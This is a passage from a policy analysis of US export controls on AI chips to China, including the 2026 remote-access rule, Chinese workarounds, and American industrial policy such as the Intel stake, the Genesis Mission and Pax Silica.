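The rules of 7 October 2022 covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them and certain chipmaking equipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The rules put into practice Jake Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead in chips.

At first, a chip needed a licence only if it both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections between its chips and sold the altered versions in China. One of them, the H800, calculated as fast as an H100. DeepSeek says it used about 2,000 H800s to train V3, the December 2024 model on which it built R1.

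In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the test of connection speed. It added a limit on performance density, which is a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by its area, so that manufacturers could not escape the rules by splitting one powerful chip into several weaker ones. It also required licences for exports to about 40 other countries through which chips might reach China, and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. The bureau said it wanted to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay below the new limits.

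The third round, in December 2024, targeted China's own chip industry more directly. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) describes its aims as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. The bureau placed export controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, added about 140 organisations to the Entity List, and issued two more foreign direct product rules. By then, officials were trying to hold back Huawei and its suppliers as well as the developers who bought from Nvidia.

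The history of Nvidia's chips shows how the boundary has moved:

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Licence required since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | No licence needed until April 2025; licences available since that summer |
| H200 | 15,832 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | Presumption of denial |

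The H200 has the same score as the H800, which Washington barred in 2023, and much faster memory. So in early 2026 the government was willing to license a better chip than one it had considered too dangerous to sell just over two years earlier. American developers had moved on to faster chips by then, which would have been a good reason to let China have the H200 under the old "sliding scale", which Sullivan had rejected.

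### The Diffusion Rule

In its last days in office, the Biden administration extended chip licensing to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers:

- **Close allies:** 18 countries, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy chips almost freely.
- **The middle tier:** about 120 countries, including India, Brazil, Poland and Singapore, faced limits on how much they could import.
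- **Countries under arms embargoes:** China, Russia and others remained shut out.

Buyers in the middle tier could get more if they accepted security conditions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the bureau wanted places willing to accept such conditions to have the best American models and the large chip clusters needed to train them. This is the closest American policy has come to Amodei's entente strategy, since it offered a share of the technology in return for accepting the coalition's terms. It also showed a difficulty with that strategy, because it put Poland and Portugal, both members of NATO and the European Union, in the middle tier.

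The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer operations to train, so this part of the rule would not have covered some of the most capable models in the world.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but days before the deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision partly to protests from industry, partners and allies. The replacement that the administration promised took 18 months.

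### Licensed sales to China

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Sales stopped, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion on chips it could no longer deliver. In July officials said they would grant licences after all. Lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, helped bring about the change, according to Observer. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips in China.

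The 15% payment had no clear precedent in export control, and critics pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. It also does nothing for security, since a chip is just as useful to the Chinese army when Washington gets a share of the price. Officials defended the sales by arguing that China should stay dependent on American technology. The payment worked against that goal, because it made American chips less profitable to sell and gave Huawei more room to compete.

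The next step was much larger because it allowed sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of an H20. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could ship H200s to "approved customers" in China, and in January the bureau replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The government's share rose to 25%, which it collects as a tariff, and AMD's comparable MI325X also qualified, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026).

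Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the manufacturer ships to customers in the United States, so for every two H200s that go to American users, one may go to China. An independent laboratory in the United States must check each shipment, and Chinese buyers must screen the people who use the chips remotely. The cap fits Huang's principle that Americans should have more chips than anyone else. But it applies to each product separately, so it does little for an American company that has moved on from H200s to Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation.

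In any case, few of these chips reached Chinese developers in 2026, because Beijing held back imports.

### Why renting was legal, or seemed to be

In 2009 and again in 2014, the bureau advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Few people then expected rented computing power to have military importance. After the chip controls took effect, Chinese developers could still rent time on servers in Malaysia that they could not import. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), which also notes that the bureau discarded the Diffusion Rule before it had a replacement.

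The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters on 31 May 2026 that a Chinese-owned company needs a licence wherever it is located. The requirement covered a ByteDance subsidiary buying chips in Singapore, but apparently not ByteDance renting them from another company. The bureau did not tell data centres to stop using chips they had already obtained without a proper licence, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026).

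A political controversy in the autumn sped up action on rented chips. The Commerce Department had investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer, over possible chip smuggling, according to a New York Times report cited by Observer. Nvidia said it had looked into earlier allegations and found no evidence of diversion. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November as questions about national security grew, and the board reinstated him on 23 November, according to TheWrap's *Jensen Huang Returns as Nvidia CEO After Scandal-Plagued Exit*. Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review* reports that the board's investigation continues and that a new committee of independent directors will oversee export compliance. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the remote-access rule as the first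 policy response to the controversy.

### The remote-access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes access to more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance). A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence before it starts serving such customers above that limit.

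#### What the threshold means

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit of 12,000,000 is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. Fewer of the newer chips would reach it, and National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s or four racks of Nvidia's GB300 system would be enough.

This limit is low by frontier AI standards. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 758 H100s more than ten years at 40% of their top speed. But DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, which 758 H100s could supply in about five months. A Chinese company that stays just under the limit can therefore train a model comparable to China's best from two years ago, or run many useful experiments, but it cannot build a new flagship model.

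The bureau measures how much computing power a customer can use at once, not for how long. A company that rents 7,000 H100s for a week is far above the limit, while one that rents 700 for a year stays below it and gets about five times as much computation. AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) notes that it is also unclear whether the bureau will count each Chinese customer separately or add them all together. If it adds them together, ten start-ups with 100 H100s each would be over the limit.

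Data centres cannot avoid the limit simply by dividing a customer's work among several sites, because the bureau adds up "linked" sites that share work as a single system. It also counts indirect access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company.

A second test has no minimum size. The bureau now says that the 2023 rule on chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent has always covered data centres where such a company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. Suppose a data centre in Johor has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 to ByteDance. Those 600 chips provide only about 9.5 million TPP, but they are 60% of the total, so under the bureau's interpretation the supplier should have had a licence. The bureau invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves, but many relied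 on its earlier advice about cloud computing. Morrison Foerster calls several of the bureau's claims about past deployments contestable.

#### Who must check, and where

Chip sellers must find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre will not or cannot say who owns the companies it serves, the bureau will presume that the seller knew of a forbidden use. This addresses an old weakness in export control, which let sellers avoid responsibility by not asking questions.

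The rule has two notable gaps. First, data centres may serve Chinese companies without a licence if the chips run only "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. The exemption excludes anything that generates text, images or code, but a data centre would have to monitor its customers closely to know what they were running. Second, the rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because the chips there have not been exported, so a Chinese company could in principle still rent them.

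Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer's purpose. The requirement covers about 45 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). In the five added countries, companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Johor more easily than a Malaysian competitor can, which helps American cloud companies in a region where they want to grow. Licence applications for the United Arab Emirates get a presumption of approval.

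The rule thus combines two views of leadership. It denies China computing power for training, as Amodei and Anthropic had asked, but leaves most of the world open to American sellers. It also formally ended the Diffusion Rule, including its tiers and its control on model weights. Little may change for Brazil and Singapore, which were in the middle tier before and need licences now.

#### The February deadline

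Data centres that were already providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must have a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Applying by then is not enough, according to AnJie Broad. VOA, the American state broadcaster, reports that the bureau confirmed the date in guidance on 1 December and said it would review applications case by case. The rule will change little if the bureau grants most of them. Legal 500 points out that the bureau has not said how it will judge applications, or what happens to a data centre that applies on time and gets no answer.

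The bureau may also lack the legal authority for the rule. It had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control computing services. The House approved the bill by 369 votes to 22, but it has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says it is unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule. The firm also sees signs of a split within the government, because the bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to act. A cloud company that lost a large Chinese customer would have good reason to sue.

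### Evidence that the controls slow China down

Huawei plans to make about 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies want, according to Wall Street Journal reporting in the Hindustan Times. Many of them are in a huge data centre in Inner Mongolia that has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest in the United States. Export controls on chipmaking machines are an important cause of this shortage, because Huawei has money and customers but cannot get enough good chips made.

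Reports about the effect on particular companies vary in quality, so the table separates companies' public statements and actions from what unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal and Reuters. The Reuters account appears in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

| Company | Public statements and actions | Reports from unnamed people |
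|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Released GLM-5.4, based on an existing model, on 23 November | Planned to release the much larger GLM-5.5 in November; it may slip to 2027 |
| Moonshot | Suspended new subscriptions in July; apologised for usage limits in October | Expects 12 months or more between major models, instead of six, if it loses all overseas computing power |
| DeepSeek | Has limited the length of documents its chatbot reads since mid-November | Moved chips from the chatbot to training; is training V5 on Huawei chips |
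| Alibaba | Its chief executive says the company is training its next Qwen models on its own chips | Its engineers say a shortage of computing power has slowed research |

The usage limits are good evidence of a shortage because they cost the companies money and annoy their customers. They are weaker evidence of the new rule's effect, since Moonshot's limits began months before it. Any popular service can run out of capacity for a while, and American companies have limited their users too.

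The reported delay at Z.ai is weaker evidence of the effect of chip controls than it first appears. GLM-5.5 was already late when the rule took effect, and one of the people who described the delay blamed it partly on American safeguards against distillation, though the same person thought the rule could postpone the model further. Moonshot's estimate is a forecast that depends on losing overseas computing power "entirely", which will not happen if the bureau grants licences or Moonshot rents below the threshold.

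Executives at Tencent and Alibaba told investors that Chinese developers will increasingly have to rely on domestic chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Listed companies can face penalties for misleading investors, so these statements deserve more weight than rumours. But they are predictions, and both companies may have an interest in making them because they sell cloud services that run on Chinese chips.

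The market for rented chips provides an independent sign that Chinese customers may be leaving. An hour on Nvidia's B300 cost $7.72 at the end of October and $7.19 a few weeks later, according to an index that The Business Times cites. One would expect prices to drop if Chinese customers were leaving, but a fall of 7% could easily have other causes. Data centres in Asia were meanwhile looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. An unnamed person also told the Wall Street Journal that bankers are reconsidering a plan to finance Nvidia chips that a Singapore company would rent to ByteDance.

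The controls have had a narrower effect than the "total lockdown" that the Shanghai investor Bob Chen spoke of. The founder of an education company told the AFP news agency that firms building products on existing models had hardly noticed the controls, because few of them train their own. If Jeffrey Ding is right that adoption matters more than invention, the controls are slowing a less important part of Chinese AI, the development of new models.

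### How Chinese developers worked around them

The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai built V3, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 respectively while the controls were in force, and critics conclude that the controls have failed. But these models are weak evidence about what controls without gaps would do, because DeepSeek trained V3 on chips it could buy lawfully until late 2023, and many developers later rented Nvidia chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than others on overseas data centres.

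This should not reassure supporters too much, because every control will have gaps. Each round so far has prompted a workaround that lasted about a year or longer, first the H800 after the 2022 controls, then the H20 and rented chips after the 2023 controls. If the next workaround lasts as long, it could cover most of the period before 2028 in which Anthropic thinks the lead matters most. According to industry insiders in the Wall Street Journal report, Chinese companies are already looking for data centres in the United States and Europe that they could use through local firms without obvious ties to China. The insiders consider this risky and doubt that the companies can find enough chips in one place to train a new model.

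Smugglers certainly bring AI chips into China, but nobody outside the trade knows how many. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, or about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had been smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Smuggling hardly matters if the lowest figure is right, but 140,000 chips would be a large part of China's supply.

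Unnamed insiders told the Wall Street Journal that China has several large computing clusters with smuggled hardware, including Blackwell chips, but that the clusters fall far short of what developers need. People familiar with Megaspeed told the newspaper that the company had arranged for billions of dollars' worth of top Nvidia chips to go to China. Huang says Nvidia has counted every chip at Megaspeed. Until investigators publish their findings, the Megaspeed allegation is not good evidence that the controls failed on that scale.

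A less visible route was for a Chinese company to design a powerful chip and have it made abroad. In 2024 analysts found a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei AI processor, and TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese customer through which the chip had apparently reached Huawei. The November rule leaves factories fewer ways to treat a customer's advanced chip as harmless, and in many cases requires the designer to have American approval. Holland & Knight warns that this will immediately disrupt designers in Israel, a close American partner, unless they already have that approval.

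### Huawei as a substitute

The chip controls protect Huawei from foreign competition in China, as Huang complains, but the controls on chipmaking machines limit how many customers Huawei can supply there. This combination hurts Chinese developers most, and Huawei could benefit from it if it solves its production problems.

Its output is already significant. If each of the 750,000 chips did half the work of an H100, one year's production would equal 375,000 H100s, more than China's whole stock in October 2025 according to the data that Abecassis and colleagues use. But chips with adequate specifications may still fail or waste time when thousands of them work together for months, as a large training run requires. In 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia chips for training.

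People familiar with the matter say DeepSeek is training V5 on Huawei's Ascend chips. If true, this would be the most important evidence so far that Chinese developers can do without Nvidia. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has confirmed it, and the Huawei chips could be used for the entire training run or only the last part.

The controls probably sped up this work. Chen says the November rule made developers more determined to switch, and the founder of the research firm iiMedia expects the change to become irreversible once Chinese chips and software work well together. But the Chinese government had been funding a domestic chip industry since at least 2014, well before the first broad controls. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, argues that Beijing had already decided not to depend on foreign technology. If he is right, selling China more Nvidia chips would have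 helped its developers in the short term without making them less likely to leave Nvidia.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the controls to widen the gap now but make China harder to pressure later. Whether that would be a good trade-off depends on how soon transformative AI arrives, as does the choice between selling and withholding chips.

### What to look for in 2027

If the gap widens in 2027, the cause could be the chip controls or the American defences against distillation, but Chan suggests a way to tell them apart. Developers use distilled material mainly in post-training, the later stage in which they refine a model's skills, while rented chips matter most for pretraining a new flagship. If Chinese companies update their existing models on schedule but release new flagships six months late, the chip controls are the more likely cause. If the updates slow down as well,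 the distillation defences probably account for much of the widening.

The rule should hurt Moonshot and Alibaba, which rely most on overseas data centres, more than Z.ai and DeepSeek, which have worked with Huawei to adapt their systems. If all four slow down equally, something other than the loss of rented chips is causing the slowdown.

DeepSeek's V5 will be the most useful test of the controls. They would look much weaker if DeepSeek trained it from start to finish on Huawei chips and CAISI's private tests placed it within about seven months of the American frontier. A model that was a year or more behind, or that DeepSeek had to finish on Nvidia chips, would be evidence that the controls are working. Even a strong V5 would not show that Huawei can make enough chips for other Chinese developers, because one company with priority access to the best ones could succeed while its competitors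 waited.

One way to test the claim that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking is to compare Huawei's output with its plans. In September 2026, before the November rule, Huawei announced two AI chips for 2027 and more for 2028 and 2029. If it releases them early or produces far more chips than it had planned, the rule may have helped the company. If it only keeps to the schedule, the critics will have little evidence that the rule made Huawei stronger.

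Outsiders can learn little about the controls from any of this if the bureau licenses most existing rentals after 17 February, or if Chinese companies quietly move their work to data centres in the United States. The bureau could help them judge by publishing how many licences it grants and how much computing power those licences cover. If the gap held steady in a year when the bureau approved nearly every application, that would be evidence against its licensing decisions, but a strict version of the rule might still work.

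## How industrial policy pursues the lead

The United States uses export controls to slow China's AI development and industrial policy to speed up its own. Industrial policy is government support for chosen industries through money, land, faster permits or guaranteed orders. AI companies hardly seem to need this support. American technology firms are committing roughly $750 billion to construction in the United States this year, according to Eurasia Review's *Technology Injunctions*.

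The security argument for subsidising companies is that what is profitable for a company may be dangerous for the country. An American chip designer gets better and cheaper chips by having them made in Taiwan. If China blockaded the island, hospitals, banks and the armed forces would suffer along with the designer, but the designer has no reason to pay to protect them. A government can therefore justify subsidising a factory in Arizona that makes the same chips at a higher cost, but not a factory or data centre that a company would have built anyway.

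### Chip subsidies and the Intel stake

The US government supported American chipmaking for decades. According to the AI Now Institute, direct investment declined from the 1990s, when the Clinton administration began to promote technology companies through trade policy instead. The CHIPS Act of 2022 revived direct investment, with $39 billion for factories and a tax credit for part of their construction cost. The Commerce Department awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion for factories in Arizona, where the company began making advanced chips in late 2024.

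Intel won awards of up to $11 billion. About $7.9 billion was for commercial factories and the rest for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the US government. Intel would get the factory money as it finished buildings or reached production targets. It had received about $2.2 billion by March 2025, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*. That month Trump called the CHIPS Act "a horrible, horrible thing", and his administration held back the remainder.

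On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. Eleven days later the Commerce Department offered to release federal money for Intel in exchange for about a tenth of the company. On a call, a department lawyer warned against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to Intel's notes, which became public through a shareholder's lawsuit. Intel signed on 22 August. Its lawyers say that there was some negotiation and that both sides benefited. A judge will hear the shareholder's case on 10 December, according to Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*.

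Kasanmascheff (2026) describes the terms of the government's stake in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*. Intel received $5.7 billion at closing and issued about 275 million shares to the Commerce Department. It set aside another 159 million shares to release as the government pays it up to $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave work. The department must generally vote as Intel's board recommends. It can buy up to 241 million more shares at $20 each, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factory business, which discourages Intel from selling the business. In return, the department dropped the construction and production targets for the money it released early.

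The US government's stake in Intel has done very well as an investment. Even after Intel's shares fell 29% on 30 October 2026, closing at $65.76, The Vanguard USA's *Intel stock falls nearly 29%, US stake loses $12 billion* (2026) values the holding at $28.5 billion, compared with the $8.9 billion in the deal. The $28.5 billion includes shares the government has not yet received, but the first 275 million shares alone were worth about $18 billion.

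However, Congress passed the CHIPS Act to get factories built, and a rising share price does not show that Intel is building them faster. Intel has one new factory running in Arizona and does not expect the next until 2028. By dropping the targets, the government also gave up its power to withhold that money if Intel fell behind.

### Land, permits and power for data centres

Data centres need large amounts of electricity. In the *Foreign Affairs* article *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025), Ben Buchanan and Tantum Collins, who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, cite an estimate that AI in the United States will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, roughly what Argentina uses. The estimate comes from Anthropic, which Buchanan advises. The United States added almost no net capacity between 2005 and 2020, then more than 100 gigawatts after Biden took office.

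In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for data centres and open federal land to them. The Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for private companies to build data centres and power plants. Buchanan and Collins complained a few months later that the government had barely begun to carry out the order. They also wrote that Trump's tax law and other decisions had gutted Biden's support for energy projects such as new transmission lines.

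On 19 November 2026 the Senate passed a bipartisan bill to shorten reviews of power plants and transmission lines. It would also make data centres pay for the energy they use and for grid upgrades, according to Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. The bill, now in the House, would protect residents from paying for a new line that serves only a data centre, but their electricity bills could still rise if demand grew faster than supply.

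Federal permits are little help when a county refuses to approve a data centre site. In this year's elections, about three-quarters of voters said they opposed a new data centre in their community, according to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) reports that voters favoured limits on data centres in 53 of 54 local ballot measures.

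More than 500 local moratoriums on data centres are in force or under way in the United States, and some communities now demand payment for approval. New York State has recommended that municipalities ask for $1 million per megawatt, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers*. At that rate, the developer of a one-gigawatt data centre would pay $1 billion. One developer has offered each household $10,000 if its project is approved.

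#### Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad

On 20 November 2026 Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres in other countries, because "China will take all of them". He then said companies could go ahead, but that he would put "a tremendous tax" on them. He admitted he had not yet told his staff.

The president cannot create a tax without Congress. IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) explains that he could not easily use a tariff either, because a data centre in Finland is not an import. The White House summary of his remarks described no mechanism, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026), and no order, rule or bill appears to have followed by early December.

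A real ban would work against the American AI Exports Program, which helps companies sell complete AI systems abroad. Some governments require their citizens' data to stay in the country, so American cloud companies without local data centres could lose customers there. If the worry is Chinese access, the remote-access rule the Commerce Department had issued four days earlier deals with it more directly.

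### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI, and later added the aim of doubling the productivity of American research and development. The Energy Department runs the mission and had chosen 297 projects by October 2026, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026).

Most of the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission grants pay for nine months of early work. Twelve larger projects share $159 million over three years. One will build a computer model of an experimental fusion machine so that operators can plan its next run faster, and another will look for molecules that separate rare-earth metals from American sources. Universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects and companies lead 19, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*.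 The programme therefore does more to help American scientists use AI than to help American companies build frontier models.

The size of the Genesis Mission depends on what one counts. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that around 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and that companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other support. Companies can probably supply their own products for less than the stated value. Grants in the first year totaled $434 million, according to UA.News' *US Department of Energy announces 12 AI grants worth $159 million*.

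Congress has been less enthusiastic than the White House. Both chambers rejected a $1.2 billion request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work. Darío Gil, who directs the programme, calls it a decade-long effort limited by its funding. The larger projects have only just begun, so it is too early to judge the programme's scientific results.

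### Defence contracts

In mid-2025 the Defense Department gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The full $800 million would be about 0.1% of what technology companies are committing to construction this year. The contracts pay for trials and military uses of AI, so they are purchases more than subsidies.

These military contracts give the government influence out of proportion to the money, as Anthropic found when it refused to drop two limits on military use. They also encourage companies to make their models available for war. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google had all loosened their rules on military use before the contracts. The armed forces have gained access to frontier models, but the companies would have developed those models anyway for their other customers.

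### The proposed grand bargain

Buchanan and Collins want to replace this collection of programmes with a "grand bargain". They argue that private money took American AI to the front but cannot supply everything it needs next. The government would provide or make possible three things:

- **Energy:** faster approval of power plants, transmission lines and grid connections, with companies paying for them.
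- **Talent:** easier immigration for scientists and engineers. About 70% of the top AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, according to a study of the years 2010 to 2021.
- **Protection from espionage:** warnings about foreign hackers, help in vetting staff and advice on security.

In return, companies would help the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI, let government experts test their models, and work with officials to keep the technology from undermining democracy. Buchanan and Collins point out that Britain and France invented the tank but suffered when Germany mastered its use first. They compare their proposed arrangement to the railways of the 1800s, which private companies mostly planned and built while the government handled permits and set safety rules.

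The proposal asks the government to do things that companies cannot. A company can buy a power plant, but it cannot issue visas or learn what a foreign intelligence service is planning. The proposal is much vaguer about what companies must do in return. Buchanan and Collins do not say what a company would lose if it took the electricity and then refused to have its models tested. They mostly describe testing as voluntary, so the bargain would depend on companies' goodwill just when competition gave them a reason to avoid delays.

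The government has not kept its side either. In September 2025 the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee on applications for H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers. In June 2026 Trump rescinded Biden's national security memorandum. Buchanan and Collins had considered its limits on domestic surveillance and human rights abuses essential to winning developers' trust.

### Pax Silica

The United States also wants its allies to help secure the supply chain. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a partnership with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel that covers minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and data centres. It had 25 signatories by August 2026 (ITIF, *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, 2026). Its founding declaration does not appear to bind them as a treaty would, and Taiwan takes part without having signed (Mondaq, *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business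 Cocktails And Other Occasions*).

On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a second declaration in San Francisco. They agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure together, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The signatories were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced chips, and the Netherlands, the home of ASML, did not sign, though the Dutch had joined the wider partnership in June.

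Pax Silica has so far produced more announcements than results:

| Commitment | What has happened |
|---|---|
| $250 million fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains | The State Department announced its intention in March; public records do not show how much it has spent |
| Cargo-checking system, starting in Panama, for up to $50 million | Applications closed in August; no confirmed award by 17 November |
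| Industrial hub of 1,620 hectares in the Philippines | No signed agreement by 3 November |
| Working groups on policy, AI adoption, supply chains, industrial hubs and security | Members proposed five in November |

The entries on the fund and the cargo system come from Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). At $250 million, the fund is small for its purpose. A single advanced chip factory costs $20 billion or more, so the fund would pay for about 1% of one unless it attracted much more private money.

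Philippine officials expect the hub to create at least 130,000 direct jobs and hope to start developing it in 2027. Hundreds of people marched against it at an investment forum, and police arrested five, according to the Daily Tribune's *Government defends Philippines' role in Pax Silica* (2026). The Daily Tribune's *No firm timeline for Pax Silica deal* (2026) reports that the head of the agency providing the land said in November that "nothing is finalized".

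### Public investment in Europe, Japan and China

The European Union wants more computing power of its own. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion plan for large AI computing centres called gigafactories. In November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen told EU leaders that Europe now planned seven of them for about €30 billion. That is roughly a twentieth of what American technology companies are committing to construction in the United States in a single year.

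The gigafactories would give European researchers and companies somewhere to train large models without depending on an American cloud company. But chips are the largest cost in an AI data centre, and the best ones come from Nvidia, so much of the money would probably go to an American supplier. Nvidia promotes the idea of "sovereign AI", which the AI Now Institute sees as a way for the company to find new customers.

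Japan is trying to rebuild its advanced chipmaking. Rapidus, a company that Toyota, Sony and six other Japanese firms founded in 2022, plans to mass-produce two-nanometre chips, among the most advanced in the world, in 2027. Its founders put in only about ¥7 billion at first, while the government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion (roughly $11 billion) by 2025. Rapidus made its first working two-nanometre transistors in July 2025. It still has to show that it can make chips in large numbers and find enough customers, while TSMC already sells two-nanometre chips.

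China supports its AI industry more broadly. It has a national chip fund and has invested heavily in electricity, and it now produces more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Buchanan and Collins add that Chinese security agencies have helped technology companies defend themselves and given them secrets stolen from American firms.

They also write that China has installed over 90 gigawatts of clean power in a single month, almost twice what American AI companies need by 2028. This comparison overstates what China added, because most of it was solar power. Solar farms produce on average perhaps 15 to 20% of their capacity, so 90 gigawatts would supply only 14 to 18 gigawatts around the clock, though that is still a lot for one month.

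### The case against subsidies in the name of security

Critics object that public support goes to an industry that is already rich. The AI Now Institute argues that companies have long cited the race with China to oppose regulation, and that the race now also brings them investment, subsidies and government help in building data centres. In its view, the leading companies are becoming too strategically important to fail. A government that relies on a company for its defence may hesitate to fine it, break it up or let it go bankrupt.

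The security label can also cover things that have little to do with security. OpenAI has argued that letting developers train models on copyrighted work is a national-security matter. Industry officials say most data-centre capacity in the United States still serves ordinary cloud computing, so a county that approves a data centre to help beat China may get one used mostly for tasks such as photo storage and payroll.

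The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) warned that such arguments were weakening competition policy. The Intel deal has since raised a more direct problem, because the Commerce Department is Intel's largest shareholder and its Bureau of Industry and Security also decides which chips Intel's competitors may export. The department's lawyer had urged Intel's board to consider how a friendly administration could help the company, including with customers. The Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) argues that such stakes disadvantage even more promising competitors.

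The free-market right also raises this objection. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute called the Intel deal "straight-up coercion", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Team’s Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court*. He fears that a company in this position will make decisions to please politicians, and that American technology, and therefore national security, will suffer.

Residents near data centres complain that they have to put up with noise and building work, and may face higher electricity bills and pressure on water supplies, for a benefit that supposedly goes to the whole country. Texas has offered data centres 20-year tax breaks, which leave less money for schools and roads unless the projects bring in enough other revenue. Payments from developers can compensate residents, but only where local officials are free to refuse the projects.

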